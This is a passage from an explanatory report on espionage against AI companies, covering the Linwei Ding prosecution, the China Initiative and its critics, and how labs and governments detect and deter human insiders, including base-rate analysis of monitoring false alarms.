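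To connect the theft to a foreign state, prosecutors pointed to Ding's December 2023 download, which came after he approached state companies. Judge Chhabria doubted that Ding committed a new theft by moving files he had already stolen to another device. He also said that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

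A case based on possession might have been stronger. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* cited the paragraph of section 1831 that covers keeping a stolen secret, and Chung's conviction rested on possession. On that theory, Ding's intent while he was looking for state customers would have mattered, because he still had Google's files. But the arguments Courthouse News reported from the hearings concerned uploading and downloading, and a judge cannot uphold a verdict on a theory the jury never heard.

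### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Staying under a year may matter more than either sum, because American immigration law makes deportation much harder to avoid after a theft sentence of a year or more. Nothing public indicates that this was the judge's reason.

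Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors could also ask a higher court to restore the espionage verdict, which would not require a second trial, but no such appeal appears to have been reported.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a company owned by one of the funds. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and was first used in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

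Under that law, officials can penalise a company for supporting or benefiting from a significant theft without proving its guilt at a trial. The sanctions are therefore not evidence that Chhabria was wrong about Ding's intent. The criminal case also did not establish what MiraclePlus knew. Prosecutors had said Ding deceived the firm with his false reference, but his slide about replicating Google's platform should have raised questions.

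### The China Initiative

In April 2025, while considering whether to dismiss the charges, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Suspicion of such bias goes back to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended two years before prosecutors charged Ding.

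Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the initiative on 1 November 2018, along with the charges against Fujian Jinhua. It aimed to find and prosecute trade-secret theft and hacking that benefited China, to deal with non-traditional collectors in universities and laboratories, and to protect critical infrastructure from hostile investment and compromised suppliers. The Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. That figure is a reason to concentrate on China, but it also reflects where investigators had been looking.

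Some serious cases in the Justice Department's China Initiative succeeded, including those against Xu Yanjun, Xiaorong You and Xiaoqing Zheng. But the initiative also included many cases about undisclosed jobs, grants and military service. The department published no complete list or definition of its cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built a database in 2021 from court records and the department's announcements. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because hackers and some other defendants stayed abroad and never faced trial, and because some cases were still open.

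Prosecutors charged many of the academics with fraud or false statements instead. They reasoned that a scientist who hid a Chinese post from an American funding agency had obtained the grant by deception. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Justice Department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. Critics replied that many of these scientists had at worst made minor administrative mistakes.

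### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant, and of failing to report a foreign bank account. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a Chinese university, but MIT said the money was for a collaboration with the institute, not for Chen personally. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. Energy Department officials had told them that the grant form did not require Chen to disclose the affiliations, and that knowing about them would not have changed the decision to fund him.

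Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, stood trial. He had a part-time post at a university in Beijing and had received research money from NASA. Since 2011 a law has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with China, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) explains. Prosecutors said that Hu had concealed the post because it might have made him ineligible for NASA funding. The FBI found no espionage, though an agent admitted in court that the bureau had watched Hu and his son for almost two years.

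The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all charges. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reported that Varlan found no evidence that Hu had intended to deceive NASA. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI's orders to look for Chinese espionage had led it to invent a crime. Varlan did not go that far. In both men's cases, investigations into suspected spying led to charges about paperwork.

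In July 2021, the department also dropped a group of cases against visiting Chinese scientists accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. One of the scientists was Chen Song, an epilepsy researcher at Stanford University, whom armed FBI agents had arrested at home the year before. Documents from these prosecutions revealed doubts within the government about how strong the cases were, according to *'Overheated'* (Queen, 2021).

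Some prosecutions of academics succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin, of lying to investigators about the Thousand Talents Program and of tax offences. He had received tens of thousands of dollars a month under his contract with a Chinese university, so the concealment was very unlikely to have been a clerical error. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

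### Evidence of ethnic disparity

Almost 90 per cent of the people in MIT Technology Review's database were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove discrimination, because Chinese officers disproportionately approach people with family ties to China. A fairer test is to compare how prosecutors and courts treated people of different heritage when the evidence was similar.

In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim studied 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, judging their ethnicity mainly from their names. About 21 per cent of the Chinese defendants were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Convicted Chinese defendants also received sentences about twice as long.

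These differences are a warning sign of possible bias, but Kim could not fully compare the strength of the evidence or the seriousness of the thefts, and the sample is so small that a few cases would change the percentages. The data end three years before the China Initiative began, so the initiative did not create any bias they reflect, although the pressure to find Chinese cases could have made it worse.

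Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. He said he had found no sign that bias or racial prejudice had affected the department's decisions, and that genuine national security concerns had driven the academic cases. But he accepted that grouping cases under China's name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and said his division would supervise cases against academics more closely. His review is weaker evidence than an independent one would be, because the department was assessing its own conduct and did not publish the case files.

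### The effect on scientists

Researchers from the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American universities in 2021. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about being watched by the US government, compared with 12 per cent of the other scientists. A general dislike of government among academics therefore probably does not fully explain the fear.

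A second survey, reported by Yu Xie and colleagues in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. A scientist who gives up federal money avoids the disclosure forms that had led to prosecutions, but the government loses the research and information about the scientist's foreign ties. The survey took place at the height of the controversy, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

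The same research team used the addresses on scientific papers to trace actual moves rather than intentions to leave. It found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some would have gone anyway, because Chinese universities were offering better posts and the pandemic had disrupted travel and visas.

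In a 2024 study of more than 113,000 American life scientists, Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared those who had collaborated with scientists in China to those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, particularly when the team took citations into account. The investigations overlapped with the China Initiative but were separate from it, so the study cannot show how much of the fall the Initiative's prosecutions caused.

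## How companies and governments detect and deter insiders

A prosecution like Linwei Ding's starts after the secret has left the company. An employer can act earlier: when it hires someone, when it decides what they can access, while they work, when a stranger approaches them, and when they travel or leave. Each defence works against only some insiders, and most slow research.

### Vetting before hiring

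Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, work history and outside ties. It works best against people who lie about who they are, such as North Korea's remote workers, because an employer can insist on meeting applicants and call their claimed former employers. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against North Korean schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies. Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to do so, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

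Vetting is much less effective against people who turn to theft after they join. Xiaoqing Zheng had worked at GE for about four years when the Thousand Talents program selected him, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. Governments repeat their checks on people with security clearances, but these don't always catch insiders either. Dongfan Chung held a secret clearance for 29 years, including the years when he was answering requests from Chinese aviation officials.

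The main drawback of background checks is delay. A government clearance can take many months, and a sought-after AI researcher will have other offers by then. Many of the best applicants also grew up abroad, where an American company cannot easily check records. A researcher from China may have relatives, a former university and an old grant there, and these ties are likely to slow the check even though they are lawful.

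### Limits on access

If only 20 people can reach a secret, a foreign intelligence service has to recruit one of them. Limits on access work best for model weights, because few employees need to copy the file. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, the chance that two employees picked at random are both disloyal is about one in a million. The rule protects much less if the second person approves requests without reading them.

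Some companies also restrict access to parts of their offices. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a building for Meta's Superintelligence Lab that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers would make it harder to plant a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room, but they don't protect against a researcher who works on the secret project and is allowed to be there.

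Restricting what teams can tell each other probably hinders research more than any other defence. Engineers learn a lot from other teams' failures, and a team that doesn't hear about a failed experiment may use computing time repeating it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. A company can reduce the harm by applying strict rules only to the model weights and the few most valuable methods, and letting staff discuss other work freely.

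### Monitoring and false alarms

Monitoring software records which files employees open and where they send data, and alerts investigators to unusual activity. It can catch people with legitimate access, whom vetting and locked doors would not stop, but it does not detect secrets they share in conversation outside work.

Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious activity, The Korea Daily reports. In a 2024 paper, its developers put the rate of false alarms below 0.01 per cent, though that figure does not measure how many thefts the system misses. But Google discovered Ding's main theft only through an outsider's tip, about 19 months after he began copying documents.

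Even an accurate test for spies flags mostly innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign state. A test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag, on average, 4.5 spies and about 50 innocent employees. Only about 8 per cent of the people flagged would be spies.

Investigators can improve the result by giving the people who failed the first test a second one:

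| Tests used | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Plus an independent test, equally accurate | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Plus an independent test that catches 80% and wrongly flags 10% | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| Plus a test as good at catching spies that repeats half the first test's mistakes | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

Two tests are independent, in this sense, if an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. A researcher who works at night and downloads large datasets might fail two software tests for the same harmless reason. Evidence of a different kind, such as the public company records that GE's staff eventually checked in Zheng's case, is more useful than a second software test. The second test also clears some of the guilty. With two equally good tests,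 about one of the five spies escapes.

False alarms take up investigators' time. If the company ran the first test every month and the test made new mistakes each time, it would wrongly flag people about 600 times a year. At two days per inquiry, that would keep at least five investigators busy full time.

In a 2003 review of polygraphs, or lie detectors, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set it to fail only about 40 innocent people, eight of the spies would pass. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

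An outside tip helps by shrinking the group to be searched. Suppose information from the FBI narrows the search to 50 employees, one of whom is a spy. The same test would then flag, on average, 0.9 spies and about 0.5 innocent people, so about 65 per cent of those flagged would be spies. GE's monitoring of Zheng succeeded under roughly these conditions, since the company already had good reason to watch one man.

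Employees may also resent monitoring. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, but not with better performance. Those studies covered software that measures how well people work, so security monitoring may have a different effect, particularly if the company explains what it records.

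### Why nationality is a poor signal

Nationality would be a poor choice for the second test. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from a country whose intelligence services recruit heavily, and that four of the five spies are among them. If the company treated all 1,000 as suspects, it would investigate 996 innocent people to find four spies, and would miss the fifth.

In this example, a spy is four times as likely as an innocent colleague to come from that country, but 90 times as likely to fail the behavioural test. Considering nationality as well would still help, because about 27 per cent of the people from that country who failed the test would be guilty, compared with 8 per cent of everyone who failed it. But that gain depends on the assumption that four of the five spies come from one country. If only one of the five came from that country, nationality would add nothing,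 because a fifth of all staff come from there.

No company knows the real proportion, and court records are a poor guide to it because investigators have concentrated on people with ties to China. A foreign service could also avoid the rule by recruiting somebody it doesn't cover, as Walter Liew did with DuPont's retired engineers. Discrimination has legal costs too. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US government claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

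The case of Wen Ho Lee shows how a weak early suspicion can narrow an investigation. The FBI arrested Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1999 after China had apparently obtained American warhead secrets. The case against him failed, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. An FBI review of the wider losses later concluded that thousands of people might have been responsible, according to The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*. Lee wrote that nobody would have accused him if he had not been Chinese. Former FBI officials blame poor supervision from headquarters, though both explanations could be true.

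### Reporting approaches

Employees who report suspicious approaches can stop a recruitment before anything is lost. The Google engineer who met a woman at his gym reported the approach, and he only had to talk with the security team. The other GE engineer, whom Xu Yanjun cultivated, accepted his invitation to China without telling the company. Reporting does not help with people like Chung, who made the first contact himself.

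Asking employees to report approaches from foreign intelligence services works only if they expect help. Someone who has already taken a paid trip is unlikely to mention it if the usual result is dismissal, and by then the intelligence service has begun asking for more. Many of the researchers China is most likely to approach already fear investigation, so a company that treats their nationality as suspicious may miss some of its best warnings.

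Senior people are a harder problem, because few employees will raise concerns about an executive's new friend. Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, recommends giving colleagues a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. At most companies, they would have to go to the board.

### Advice on travel and events

Travel advice mainly protects employees who would never knowingly help a spy. In 2026 the advice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS. The Korea Daily reports that workers at leading AI companies must also use privacy screens on public transport and wipe office whiteboards in case cleaning staff leak the contents.

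A privacy screen is cheap and would help against the kind of photography that prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu of attempting. It would not have protected employees at home, where D'iu stalked some of them, according to *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026).

Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, IANS reports. Like judging people by nationality, this is a bad idea because almost everyone it singles out is harmless. It also would not have covered married people such as Jensen Huang. Staying away from conferences altogether would protect more secrets, but researchers go there to learn about other people's work and to recruit.

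Nobody seems to have measured whether travel advice prevents recruitment. The best argument for it is that most of it is cheap.

### Checks at departure

Employees who plan to take files to a new job often copy them near the end of the old one. In 2018 Xiaolang Zhang downloaded trade secrets from Apple's self-driving car project shortly before leaving for Xiaopeng Motors, a Chinese electric-car company. He pleaded guilty in 2022. Tromblay describes another engineer on the project, Weibao Wang, who accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company in late 2017 and did not tell Apple for more than four months. Wang allegedly opened large amounts of confidential material in his last days at Apple. He then left for China, so he has not been tried on the charges.

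A check that starts when someone resigns would cover those last days but not the four months before them, which is a reason to review earlier activity too.

The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* describes a researcher at a large company who resigned, saying she had to help her family in China. Extra monitoring showed that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and was passing them information. The article does not name the company, a client of the security intelligence firm Strider Technologies, so outsiders cannot check the story.

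Many employers also ask departing employees to sign a statement that they have kept nothing. Xiaorong You signed one, but her employer recovered no files as a result. A false statement can still help prosecutors show later that the signer knew they were breaking the rules.

File checks take little time from research, but they cannot remove what a researcher remembers. Paid leave between jobs can make that knowledge less valuable, because AI methods improve so quickly that a secret can lose much of its value in a year. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. But researchers do no research during that leave, and California's courts would generally not enforce such a ban.

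### What AI companies have promised and whom they have hired

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable models, with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic's risk report lists model-weight security among the protections for these models. But just before the announcement, the company had changed its policy so that this level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as one of the commitments Anthropic weakened without openly admitting it.

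The new wording left out insiders such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. This made the written policy more realistic, since leading AI companies have acknowledged that they cannot yet stop such insiders, but it also removed a standard that outsiders could have held the company to.

Anthropic has since expanded its security staff. Workforce data from Revelio Labs, which Reuters compiled in November 2026 and Ma summarises, show how many people three companies hired for counterintelligence work:

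| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so salaries for the 71 people hired in 2026 would total about $14 million to $36 million a year, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. The figures count new hires, not total staff, and the companies were growing quickly anyway. "Counterintelligence" may also include people who track hackers and never deal with employees. Hiring more investigators shows that the companies take the threat more seriously, but it doesn't show whether they catch more spies.

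Much of the new staff comes from government, which loses some experienced people as a result. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, Constantin reports. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people.

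### The American government's role

Companies still need the government for things they cannot do themselves, such as intercepting a foreign service's messages or arresting its officers. The FBI also supplied the leads in the Zheng and Chung cases. Some executives complain that help from military investigators is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

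The Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to stop foreign adversaries from acquiring sensitive technology. By the end of 2024 it had brought charges in 25 criminal cases, including Ding's, but many of the others concerned smuggling and export controls rather than insiders. The New York Times reported in December 2026, citing six people, that the Trump administration had since disbanded the Strike Force. The closure seems to have attracted little attention. *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, published by the law firm Steptoe earlier that year, still cited the Strike Force as a reason to expect more cases.

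The FBI has moved agents away from counterintelligence. Data that Senator Mark Warner obtained from the bureau in 2025 showed that it had assigned about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, and more than 40 per cent in its largest field offices. By October 2026, counterintelligence squads in many field offices had fallen to as little as half strength, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes the cuts to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration. In 1992, after the Cold War, the bureau similarly moved about 300 agents from counterintelligence to violent crime.

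The FBI told The Bulwark that it was working with other agencies and publicising adversaries' methods. It has also kept making arrests, including those of Alfozan and D'iu in October 2026. But both suspects had already attracted attention, one because OpenAI found a recorder and the other because someone called the police. Smaller FBI squads would be more likely to miss a careful source whom nobody had reported.

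On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These "may include" help with vetting staff, as well as shared intelligence about threats and better security at data centres. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

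Government vetting could fill a gap, because officials can compare an applicant's name and contacts with intelligence files. It also risks false alarms. If an agency advised against hiring someone because of a secret report, the applicant might never learn why or have a chance to correct a mistake. The memorandum does not explain how an applicant could appeal. It also does not cover companies that decline to take part, which may have the weakest security.

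Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the government was doing too little. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House had recently ordered the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies, but had no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

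A White House official answered such criticism by telling The New York Times that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. One was the AI task force that the Justice Department created in November. It will coordinate all the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The task force is too new to have a record, but it covers much more than espionage, so it might replace the Strike Force's work or make it a lower priority.

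### Proposals for pre-emption

Tromblay argues that because the US government has limited resources, it should try to prevent economic espionage instead of investigating it afterwards. He wants it to refuse visas to students from Chinese universities that have featured in theft cases, regulate what Chinese companies can do when they open new businesses in the United States, and make forecasting economic espionage an intelligence priority.

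The university blacklist has the most serious drawbacks. If 2,000 graduates of a listed university applied for visas and five of them would later steal something, the blacklist would stop all five but also turn away 1,995 people who would not. A student who wanted to steal could first take a degree elsewhere, and the list would have no effect on someone like Ding, who was already working in the United States.

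A narrower version of this policy has existed since 2020, when a presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students with links to organisations that support China's military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

Tromblay's blacklist would also lose the United States researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States. Most Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay for years, so turning them away would leave more of them working for Chinese laboratories. Tromblay accepts that the movement of talent benefits innovation, but does not estimate how much of that movement his blacklist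 would stop.

The case for his proposal on investment is stronger. In 2014 a Chinese company set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Houston to obtain technology for a foam that keeps deep-sea equipment afloat. The subsidiary's president, Shan Shi, hired people who had worked for a Swedish competitor, and some of them supplied its trade secrets. A US court convicted him of conspiracy in 2019 and sentenced him to 16 months. The committee that reviews foreign investment generally examines purchases of, and stakes in, existing American businesses, so a new company like Shi's can escape review. But wider reviews would also catch ordinary research centres that employ American engineers, and criminal law did eventually work against Shi.

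Better forecasting is the easiest of the three proposals to accept because it would exclude nobody. Tromblay disputes an old FBI view that China gathers information haphazardly through thousands of amateurs, citing three separate cases involving Apple's self-driving car project. If China does select its targets, analysts could warn the companies most at risk. Plans like Made in China 2025 are too broad to identify those companies by themselves, so analysts would need more specific evidence, such as the names of factories that lack a particular part.

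All these measures could encourage the same kind of suspicion that critics saw in the China Initiative. The Cipher Brief's article recommends publishing the whole counterintelligence strategy so that people can examine it for bias. Officials could publish the rules and the number of people affected without revealing what they monitor for.

### China's limits on its own experts

China restricts its own researchers more directly. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was necessary. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. The Information, a technology publication,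 reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

Having researchers report their trips would help Chinese officials notice foreign recruiters. It could also help China collect technology, since a researcher just back from a conference has heard what foreign colleagues are doing. The KGB similarly questioned Soviet scientists about their trips.

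An American company can advise staff against a trip or refuse to pay for it, but it cannot legally confiscate their passports. China's approach probably does more to keep a particular expert away from foreign intelligence officers, although no public evidence shows how many secrets it has protected. It also keeps Chinese experts away from foreign researchers and may discourage Chinese scientists abroad from going home, since they might not be free to leave again. The United States benefits from that reluctance as long as those scientists feel welcome to stay.
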